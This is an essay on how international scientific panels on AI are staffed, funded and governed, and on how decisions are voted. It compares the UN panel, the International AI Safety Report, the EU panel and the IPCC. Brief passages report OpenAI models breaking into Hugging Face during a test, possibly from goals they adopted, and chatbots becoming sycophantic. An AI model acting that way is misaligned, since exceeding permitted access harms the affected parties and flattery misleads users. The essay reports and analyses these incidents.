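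This arrangement lets governments see a draft and object to it without giving them, or their nominees, a veto. It also makes clear who is to blame for a mistake. And a chair can bring in new writers for each edition as the technology changes, whereas the UN is committed to the same 40 people until 2029. But so much depends on the chair that a government that distrusts Bengio's judgement has little reason to trust the report, even if many countries sent advisers.

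For the EU AI Act's scientific panel, the European Commission recruited 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. It looked for skills such as evaluating what models can do, assessing cyberattack risks and measuring computation. Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience and had to be independent of any AI provider, according to the Commission's call for applicants. At least 80% of those chosen had to come from the EU or the four countries of the European Free Trade Association, with no more than three from any one country. Of the 60 experts, 50 came from these countries and ten from elsewhere, including the United States, China and Ukraine.

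| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the people | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | Governments and organisations nominate the advisers, but not the writers | The European Commission, after an open call |
| Size | 40 | More than 30 writers, plus advisers | 60 |
| Main basis for selection | Expertise, with balance by region and gender | Expertise for writers, nomination for advisers | Skills that the AI Office needs |
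| Who controls the text | All the members, by broad consensus | The writers, under the chair | The panel advises, and the AI Office decides what to do |

The EU's selection was easier because the job was narrower. When a panel's job is to help regulators test models, it is easy to list the skills its members need. The UN panel has to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI in general, and almost any scholar could claim some relevant expertise.

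The three bodies also share people. Bengio sits on the EU panel too. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and several of the Safety Report's writers and advisers sit on the EU panel. Experts on frontier AI are scarce, so some overlap is hard to avoid. But if the three bodies reach the same conclusion, governments should not treat it as three independent findings.

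### Two panels that lost trust

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethics guidelines. A former president of Nokia chaired the group. When the guidelines came out in April 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, attacked them in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as "ethics washing". He counted four ethicists in the group and complained about industry's influence.

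Metzinger had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, industry members insisted on removing the phrase, and the published text used "critical concerns" instead. He is only one member of the group, and he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time. The EU AI Act, which elected politicians later negotiated, supports him to some extent. It bans social scoring outright, so the legislature was willing to pass something stronger than the experts had produced.

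On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-person ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year. One of the eight, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon declined the invitation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

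Google's aim was reasonable, since a council without conservatives would have struggled to convince much of the American public that it was impartial. But the company had picked the members itself, without an open call, so when people objected to a member, it could not point to a procedure that they had reason to respect. The UN could at least point to published criteria and 2,600 applications, although these did not win over the United States.

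### Does a mixed group estimate better?

Metzinger assumed that more ethicists would have produced better guidelines, and supporters of mixed panels often make a similar assumption about disciplines in general. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, has done the most to express the idea mathematically. In *Making the Difference*, he argues that people with diverse tools can beat people of high individual ability at solving problems and making predictions.

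For predictions, the main result is the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose several people estimate a number and the group adopts their average. Then the group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. If θ is the true value, *s*ᵢ is the estimate of member *i*, *n* is the number of members and *c* is their average estimate, then

(*c* − θ)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − θ)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *c*)²

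This holds for any set of numbers. We can prove it by writing each member's error, *s*ᵢ − θ, as (*s*ᵢ − *c*) + (*c* − θ), then squaring it and averaging over all members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero.

Suppose AI models will be able to do a certain task 10 months from now, and three experts estimate how long it will be until they can.

| Estimates | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
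|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 10, 20 | 12 | 38.7 | 34.7 | 4 |
| 18, 20, 22 | 20 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 6, 20, 40 | 22 | 338.7 | 194.7 | 144 |

In the top row the experts disagree a lot, but some estimates are too low and others too high, so most of the error cancels. In the middle row they nearly agree and are all wrong in the same direction. A government that saw only the estimates would probably put more trust in the experts who agreed.

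The bottom row shows that more diversity does not always help. Its estimates vary far more than those in the top row, yet the group does much worse, because adding a wild guess raises the average error as well as the variance. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stresses that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the equation and accuses Page of a basic mathematical error in using it to argue for diversity. The theorem guarantees only that a group's squared error is no greater than the average of its members' squared errors. The group can still do worse than its best member, as in the top row, where one expert got the answer exactly right, but nobody knows beforehand which expert that will be.

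A panel therefore gains from competent members who make different mistakes. Discipline is at best a rough guide to whether their mistakes will differ. Two computer scientists may make quite different mistakes if one runs experiments on models and the other studies how hospitals use them, while a lawyer and an engineer who rely on the same benchmark scores may make the same ones.

The theorem doesn't apply to questions of value, because it needs a true value, θ, from which to measure errors. Suppose three panel members are asked what yearly risk of catastrophe a society should accept, and they answer one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100. The average is about one in 300, almost entirely because of the most permissive member. Some philosophers believe such questions have correct answers, but even if they are right, no later measurement will reveal those answers, and there is no reason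 to expect people's moral errors to cancel out. Adding ethicists to a panel may improve its reasoning about values, but the theorem doesn't support averaging their views.

### Does a mixed group solve problems better?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Page made a bolder claim. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a team of problem solvers chosen at random from a large, diverse pool beats a team of the best individual performers. Supporters of diversity often shorten this to "diversity trumps ability".

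An example from Romaniega shows how the theorem works. A problem has four possible solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Each solver has a fixed way of improving on a solution:

| Starting from | Ann moves to | Ben moves to | Cy moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | *d* | *d* | *d* |

If each starting point is equally likely, Ann does best alone, with an average result of 0.75 against about 0.69 each for Ben and Cy. But a team of copies of Ann that starts at *a* gets stuck at *b*. Ann and Ben together can go from *a* to *b* to *c* to *d*, the best solution. (The names are added here.)

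Hong and Page assume an unlimited supply of copies of each solver. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all copies of Ann, while a big random team almost certainly includes everyone needed to reach *d*. So the theorem compares a team with every skill to a team with only one, and real selectors would never fill a panel with copies of one person.

The other assumptions are demanding too. No solver ever makes a solution worse, and whenever the group is short of the best solution, somebody in the pool can improve on it. All the solvers also agree on how good each solution is. Romaniega points out that under these conditions the random team always finds the right answer unanimously, and shows that ability wins once more realistic assumptions replace them. The mathematician Abigail Thompson had already called the arguments fundamentally flawed, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*

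Computer simulations have not settled whether diverse teams outperform teams of the best individual performers. In some simulations, the best performers do better when similar solutions have similar values, but diverse teams regain their advantage when there are more methods to draw on. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

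People with different skills can still help when others are stuck, as Ben helps Ann, but this modest point hardly needs a theorem, and we can't use it to work out how many lawyers or engineers a panel needs. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution, which isn't true in most disputes about AI risk. Romaniega mainly criticizes Landemore, who has used the theorem to argue that democracy makes good decisions. The case for asking citizens how much AI risk to accept doesn't need the theorem, because citizens bear the risk.

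### What happens in real groups

The models assume that members share what they know, but real groups often don't. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups of students to choose the best of three candidates for a post. Each student had only part of the information, divided so that the best candidate looked good only to someone who combined the parts. Most groups chose the wrong person because they spent their time discussing what everybody already knew. When Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 such studies in 2012, they found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all the information.

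This finding is a problem for interdisciplinary panels, which exist to bring together scattered knowledge. Telling members who knows what is a partial remedy. In a 1995 experiment by Stasser and colleagues, members of groups solving a murder mystery shared more of the information that only they had when everyone knew who was the expert on which suspect. A panel's chair can likewise announce each member's expertise and ask the relevant experts to speak first. This seems especially worthwhile when there is a single economist among 40 members.

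A 2011 review of many workplace studies by Suzanne Bell and colleagues found that teams with a variety of professional backgrounds performed slightly better, mainly at creative and design work. None of this research tested a panel of eminent scientists writing a report for governments, so it is better evidence about how to run a mixed panel than about whether to have one.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, came closer to the real case with a tournament in 2022. The participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks, and 89 "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. For several months they made forecasts, argued in teams and earned rewards for persuading others, but the two groups were still far apart at the end. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction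 by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

### How well have AI experts predicted AI?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's questions had answers by 2025. Across all subjects, the Institute found no clear difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters. On AI, the experts did better, but both groups did badly. Four questions asked how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the experts had given a probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%. One question asked whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

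In a later study, the Institute found the same tendency in biology. It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when an AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected it after 2030, but a model released in April 2025 had already done it.

These results give some support to filling a panel with AI specialists, because the specialists were less wrong about AI than talented generalists. But both groups erred in the same direction, like the experts in the example who guessed 18, 20 and 22 months, so combining their forecasts would not have cancelled the error. To avoid repeating it, a panel would do better to study why the forecasts were too low, and to tell governments that AI has tended to progress faster than experts expected.

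Track records could also help with selection. The UN judged candidates by their credentials, which show that someone has done good research but not that they can predict what will happen next. A panel could ask each member for probabilities on questions that will be settled within a year, such as whether a model will pass a particular cybersecurity test. By the end of a three-year term, those choosing the next panel would have forecasting records to consider alongside CVs. They should not rely on these records too heavily, because the Institute found no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected. A good record therefore will not show who is right about the risk of catastrophe.

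### What 40 people can agree on

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members wrote it in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Under these conditions, wording that nobody objects to has a great advantage over wording that most members think is better.

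Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's report does this in its definition of AI. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined". The EU AI Act also left the term out, but described AI as "designed" to operate with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer. The UN panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers.

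Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, thinks this affects the rest of the report. The report says chatbots developed sycophancy, a habit of flattering users, although companies trained the chatbots and chose to release them. Governments without their own AI researchers may adopt the panel's language and then find it harder to see whom to hold responsible. In Salvaggio's view, a panel that had to be neutral and reach consensus could not openly describe the conflict between the AI industry and the people it harms.

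The criticism goes too far in places. A law can define AI without mentioning people and still place duties on them, as the EU AI Act does by defining a "provider" separately. Developers also don't choose everything their models do. OpenAI did not design its models to break into Hugging Face, so describing the break-in purely as a design decision would be misleading. But OpenAI built the models and ran the test, and a good account would include both facts. A better starting point for the definition appears elsewhere in the panel's report, where the panel states that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm in the online information environment.

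More lawyers might have helped, since lawyers habitually ask who did something and who is accountable for it. But they could not have fixed the problem alone, because under a consensus rule other members can still resist a sentence that assigns responsibility.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report plays down disagreements, although the panel's mandate is to document them as well as consensus. They also object that the report does not explain why it gives so much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, so readers cannot tell whether this reflects the evidence or the interests of prominent members. Dignum served on the advisory body that recommended the panel, so at least one of the critics did not oppose it from the start.

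In the United Nations report, the panel lists subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and on the economy as a whole. But governments need to know both where the evidence is thin and where panel members disagree about what it shows. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing competing views with the basis for each, along with the rules for deciding what counts as consensus.

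A panel can do this and still produce a common text. Each member could write down an estimate and the reasons for it before discussion starts, so that the most famous member does not influence the rest. Small groups could then discuss the question and produce their own estimates. In an experiment with more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that the average of the answers four groups of five gave after discussion was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual guesses. The questions tested general knowledge, so the method might work less well for AI risk, but a panel of 40 could easily try it with eight groups of five.

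The panel should publish the whole range of estimates as well as the average. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the risk for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic at 0.12%. A government would learn more from those two figures, and the reasons behind them, than from the midpoint of about 10%.

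## Keeping the experts independent of companies and governments

Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, or depend on those companies for grants, computing power or access. A panel loses knowledge if it excludes them all, but may go easy on those companies if they are members. A panel controlled by governments is unlikely to tell them anything unwelcome, though governments may ignore a panel they have no part in.

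The evidence on how far money sways experts is better in medicine than in AI. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined 15 years of votes by outside advisers to the US drug regulator and found that advisers whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its product. Advisers who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

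This suggests that a panel member who works for one AI developer is a greater concern than a professor with small grants from several. But the drug advisers were voting on a single company's product, whereas rival AI developers all have an interest in light regulation, so ties to several of them may still bias a panel member.

### Disclosure and recusal

The UN General Assembly required candidates for the UN panel to disclose their conflicts of interest when nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed. Even the International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed this duty when it appeared in a draft, saying it would help make the panel's work impartial (ICC, 2025). But the final resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that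 the panel's first report contains no declarations by individual members.

Tucker and colleagues describe three ways of handling experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency puts the forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations, as the medicines agency does.

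Keeping experts' ties to companies secret can make people distrust their advice, as WHO found after the 2009 swine flu pandemic. In 2010 Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that experts who had helped WHO plan for a flu pandemic had also done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from its guidance. WHO had not told the public. An outside review later found no evidence of wrongdoing, but by then many people suspected that the companies had shaped the advice. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers study panels set up by the world's science academies, likewise says that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are.

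Disclosure alone can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who kept it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

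Disclosure therefore needs a consequence, and the mildest is recusal, where a member takes no part in decisions that affect their own interests. The UN panel could have used such a rule in its first report. The executive summary praises AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Panel member Joëlle Barral is a senior director at Google DeepMind, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The report also lists GigaChat, a family of models from the Russian bank Sberbank, as an example of open models. Andrei Neznamov, the panel's Russian member, works at Sberbank. Both passages may be fair, and there is no evidence that either member influenced them. With a recusal rule and a record of who had stepped aside, the panel could show that neither member had influenced them.

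Recusal is less useful when a finding affects every developer. In its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considered two explanations. One was that basic cybersecurity had failed, and the other, which the panel thought more worrying, was that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own. A rival of OpenAI would much prefer the first explanation, because the second applies to its own models too. Recusing everyone with a stake in that choice would exclude employees of every frontier developer. The panel stressed the explanation that the industry would like less, which is some evidence that its company members do not control it.

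### Exclusion and limits on affiliation

Negotiators argued about how much to shield the panel from governments, but they widely agreed on shielding it from technology companies. Even so, Oweke notes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at US technology companies. Some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

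The limit of two members per organisation stops any single company from dominating the panel, but employees of 20 companies could have filled all 40 seats without breaking that limit. A limit on industry as a whole would prevent this. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested allowing no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group.

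The European Union (2025) went further by excluding developers' staff from its scientific panel, and it still found 60 experts. It could do without insiders because its AI Office can demand documents from developers, a power the UN panel lacks.

For a panel that assesses companies, it seems better to hear their current employees as witnesses than to have them as members. The UN panel's company members usually have to keep their employers' secrets, so they mostly bring general know-how, which a panel can get in other ways. The UN panel could instead question company scientists in its informal consultations, without giving them a say over the text. This would fit the United Nations University's (2025) recommendation that scientific panels draw on private-sector insight while avoiding conflicts of interest.

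Keeping the experts independent would not make their evidence independent. Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own models, yet relies heavily on results from developers and people close to them. At a minimum, the panel could say which findings are based on a company's own tests.

A tie to a government raises similar questions. The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate raised concerns about a conflict of interest, saying the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Governments voted on the whole list,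 so Ukraine could not reject only that nominee.

Ukraine's question was reasonable, even though Ukraine is at war with Russia and might have objected to any Russian nominee. Someone who works for a state-owned bank that develops AI has both commercial and government ties. But a rule against such ties would also have to cover scientists at state laboratories elsewhere, and the panel would lose many good people. A committee of outsiders could judge objections against a written standard before the vote. Without such a committee, rival governments could use conflict-of-interest claims to keep out each other's experts.

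### Money and staff

As "experts on mission", UN panel members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise gives them grounds to refuse an order, but it does much less to protect them from the subtler pressure of wanting to keep a job or a grant.

The panel depends on donations, which the resolution says donors should disclose. Its first report, published by the United Nations, acknowledges the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which belongs to a philanthropic group started by eBay's founder, but does not give amounts or conditions. None of the three countries is home to a leading frontier developer, so the arrangement is less worrying than if the United States or China paid most of the bill. But the panel is still short of money. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*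 (2026) records Bengio asking governments in June to keep paying for in-person meetings. Depending on a government for that funding makes it harder for the panel to publish findings the government would not welcome.

Tucker and colleagues propose pooling the donations so that nobody can connect a particular government's money with a particular piece of work. Pooling would help, but governments could still refuse to contribute. The United States stopped contributing to the IPCC in 2017, and other countries had to fill the gap.

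Members' own links to donors have also caused trouble. On 25 September Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel's brief on the OpenAI break-in, published four days earlier, was not lenient towards the industry, but that doesn't rule out donor influence. Some early backers of both companies gave money because they feared what AI might do, and they might welcome a more alarming report. Readers can't judge whether such ties affected the panel's work without knowing which members have ties to which donors.

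Governments also wanted the experts to be independent of the UN. UN agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI, and Oweke writes that some have given governments self-serving advice about rules and procedure. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide logistics and leave the content to the experts. They did not want to put the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in charge of the secretariat, but it coordinates the secretariat.

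The United Nations says in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings do not need UN approval. Three people from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the first report. They answered to the panel on content and to the university only on administration. Another nine staff members from five UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, served as rapporteurs.

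The report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. This would suit the UN bodies whose staff helped with the report, though it may be good advice and the experts may have thought of it themselves. A clear record of who drafted what would show where the idea came from. Tucker and colleagues want a firm separation between the scientific work and the secretariat that coordinates it, because the secretariat has its own policy aims.

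### The rules the UN panel has published

When governments founded the panel, they could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's leaders to work out the procedures. At the IPCC, by contrast, all member governments decide the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval in a plenary meeting.

On the day of the appointments, the United Kingdom urged the new members to agree on and publish their methods for writing reports, using evidence and managing disagreements. In June it asked again whether the panel would publish its methods. The EU asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, and how it would stop members' employers from gaining access to its discussions.

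At the June meeting, Bengio described how the members work. They chose among seven working groups, each with a volunteer facilitator who has no extra say. Every member can read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, makes urgent editorial decisions, and any member can join its meetings. This openness makes it harder for a few people to add something to the text unnoticed.

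Ressa, the other co-chair, answered the questions about independence by citing the balanced membership, members' service as individuals, collective drafting and continued contact with every region. None of these is a rule for when a member should step aside. She also said that any member could refuse to support a formulation and that "dissent stays visible". Dissent may be visible to the other members, but the published report does not attach a dissent to any finding or give the number of members who disagreed.

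The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have published its rules of procedure or a conflict-of-interest policy. Its website had no section for rules in July 2026. There is precedent for such a delay. The IPCC adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, 23 years after its founding, and only after a review by the world's science academies recommended one. But the AI panel's members serve for only three years, so a similar delay would outlast their terms.

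The EU set out more of this in advance. Each expert on its panel publicly declares their interests, and the AI Office must actively manage conflicts of interest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the panel adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority and reviews them at least every two years. However, it needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt them, so it is less independent of its host than the UN panel.

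| | UN panel | EU scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of interest | Compulsory, but none in the first report | Public | Confidential, with review by a committee |
| Staff of companies with a stake | Allowed, up to two per company | Developers' staff excluded | Allowed |
| Who sets the procedures | The panel | EU law, then the panel with its secretariat | Governments |
| Government approval of the text | None | None | Line by line, for the summary |

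Rules on dissent affect a panel's independence as well as the clarity of its reports. When a panel works by consensus, a member with a conflict of interest can hold out for weaker wording without readers knowing. If a majority could publish the stronger wording and dissenters had to sign a note explaining their objections, readers could see who objected and why.

### What happens when governments approve the text

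The IPCC's scientists draft a summary for policymakers, and governments comment on it in writing. Government delegates then meet the scientists, usually for several days, and go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, which governments accept without editing each line. Governments can therefore soften or delete a finding in the summary much more easily than they can insert a false one.

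At an IPCC meeting in Madrid in 1995, the scientists wanted to say that humans had an "appreciable" influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted, and after a long argument the meeting settled on "discernible". The weaker sentence still became one of the most influential in the IPCC's history.

Governments made deeper cuts in Berlin in 2014, removing figures that grouped countries' emissions by income because some countries feared that the categories would count against them in climate negotiations. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the draft summary's text on that subject. The material remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

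Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared drafts of the summaries and found that they grew longer during approval. Several of these researchers had helped run the process, so they knew it well but were not neutral. The evidence suggests that approval adds qualifications and removes comparisons that embarrass particular countries, but usually leaves the main scientific findings intact.

An AI panel's reports would contain many comparisons between countries that could be lost if every government had to approve the text. For example, according to the UN panel's first report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Under such a rule, either country could have demanded the removal of that sentence.

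The argument for line-by-line approval is that a government can't easily dismiss a sentence it has agreed to. Research on whether this works is limited. In the Global Environmental Assessment project, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues compared many assessments and concluded that people use those they find relevant, credible and fair, and that taking part helps persuade people that an assessment has these qualities. But these were case studies and did not isolate the effect of approval.

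Two other cases suggest that having governments approve a report's summary is neither enough to secure their support nor necessary for it. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. The scientists who assess the ozone layer for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects it, write their summary without government approval, and governments have used their assessments to tighten the treaty several times. This shows that scientists can keep control of the text and influence governments' decisions, although ozone was an easier problem because a few companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes were available.

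### Should governments have any link to the panel?

The dispute over nominations was part of a wider one about government influence. According to Oweke, the developing countries also wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the UN panel's administration and governance, but did not ask to approve its findings. Oweke argues that governments trust an institution more when it responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances. If scientists work in complete isolation, policymakers may find the results irrelevant. Ressa told the General Assembly that developing countries understood better than anyone what it means to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect.

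Richer countries resisted a link. The argument against one is that scientists need to be free to publish evidence that governments dislike. Even a modest link can give governments a way to apply pressure. A government that helps set the budget and the rules can delay a report without changing its text. Oweke, who represented the developing countries, accepts that too much government involvement damages credibility, and notes that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more political.

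The panel's remaining link to governments is limited. Its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. At the first briefing, each country had three minutes to speak, and Morocco's delegate was cut off while explaining why the panel mattered. The UN Transcripts record also shows that the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", although the panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy.

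An early draft of the resolution had an Advisory Committee alongside the Expert Committee. Morse and colleagues proposed an advisory council that could review the report and add dissenting footnotes. A government could then record its objection under its own name without changing the scientists' words. Some governments would probably use the footnotes for propaganda, but that is less harmful than letting them delete findings.

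The developing countries' request and the richer countries' fear concern different powers, so they are easier to reconcile than they seemed during the negotiations. Governments could approve the panel's conflict-of-interest rules, suggest questions and respond publicly to drafts, while the experts decide what the evidence supports. The experts should be able to publish on schedule even when governments can't agree, so that no government can use the rules to block a report.

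## Deciding which governments have a seat and a vote

Experts can keep control of their own reports, but governments will decide the budget and any binding rules, so the body's designers have to choose which governments take part. They could give every country a seat, as the UN does, set up a small council of the states that matter most, or start with a coalition of willing countries and add members later.

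### A seat for every country

The General Assembly's vote on the UN panel in February 2026 shows that universal membership lets a majority outvote a powerful country but doesn't guarantee that country's support. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. According to UNRIC, its delegate spoke "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said will decide how countries compete this century.

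The panel can't regulate anything, so the complaint about regulation doesn't apply to it. But assessments can lead to rules, as the IPCC's did on climate, so a government that wants no global rules has some reason to object early.

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote and repeated the bloc's call for developing countries to have a fair part in governing AI. Spain's delegate, who also spoke for Costa Rica, answered the point about sovereignty by saying that AI makes countries dependent on one another and so requires frameworks "that no State can build by itself". Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and other countries including Australia, Israel and South Korea, all close American partners. At the same meeting, an American was appointed to the UN's inspection unit without a vote, so the United States was not boycotting UN appointments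 in general.

The result somewhat overstates support for the panel. Of the UN's 193 members, 72 did not vote, and governments risked little by voting yes because the panel can't bind anyone. Probably fewer than 117 governments would have voted to let inspectors into their own companies.

Universal membership would give the body the most legitimacy. Chesterman and Hall point out that AI will reshape schools, hospitals and labour markets in countries that build no powerful models. Most of these countries can't regulate frontier AI themselves, and without a seat they will adopt rules that others wrote. But the UN's AI bodies, which include every country, have no power over any of them.

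Equal votes also don't reflect how unevenly the AI industry is distributed among countries. The 129 least populous members would make up a two-thirds majority of the Assembly, but they have only about a tenth of the world's people and very little of its AI industry. A resolution they passed against the wishes of the United States and China would probably change nothing in either country.

### How many objections stop a decision

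Under consensus, any member can stop a decision by objecting. A veto gives that power only to certain members. Under two-thirds voting in a large body, no member can block a decision alone, but just over a third of the members can block it together.

Suppose each of *n* members has the same probability *q* of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance of consensus is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table compares this with the chance that the proposal passes by a two-thirds vote, assuming that everyone votes.

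| Members | Consensus, *q* = 1% | Consensus, *q* = 20% | Two-thirds vote, *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 64% | 64% |
| 35 | 70% | 0.04% | 97% |
| 193 | 14% | Almost zero | Over 99.9% |

A small council is faster only if its members tend to agree. Two rival governments that each object 20% of the time will agree less often than 35 friendly governments that each object 1% of the time.

Under a consensus rule, governments usually bargain over a proposal and weaken it until all of them can accept it. In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted without a vote the resolution creating the UN panel, after negotiators had dropped the planned talks on a declaration. Six months later, the United States could not block the appointments to the panel because they needed only a majority.

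Majority voting has its own weakness because governments that oppose the result can ignore it. In 2017, 122 governments voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the vote, and none has joined the treaty.

Weighted votes are one way to keep powerful states interested. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes ITER, a fusion project whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU. The EU has about 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%, but many decisions must be unanimous.

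Another method is to require a majority in each of two groups. Under the Montreal Protocol, some decisions need two-thirds of the countries voting, including a majority of both the developing and the developed countries. An AI body could divide its members into countries that host frontier developers and countries that do not. But if only the United States and China counted as hosts, a majority of hosts would require both, so each would in effect have a veto.

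### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, would openly give the United States and China that veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

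An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and each member would have a veto. Under the Council, a technical body led by a Director-General would coordinate the restrictions and check that countries comply. Other countries would join the agreement, and the Council could later admit to its membership states with great power or special leverage over AI.

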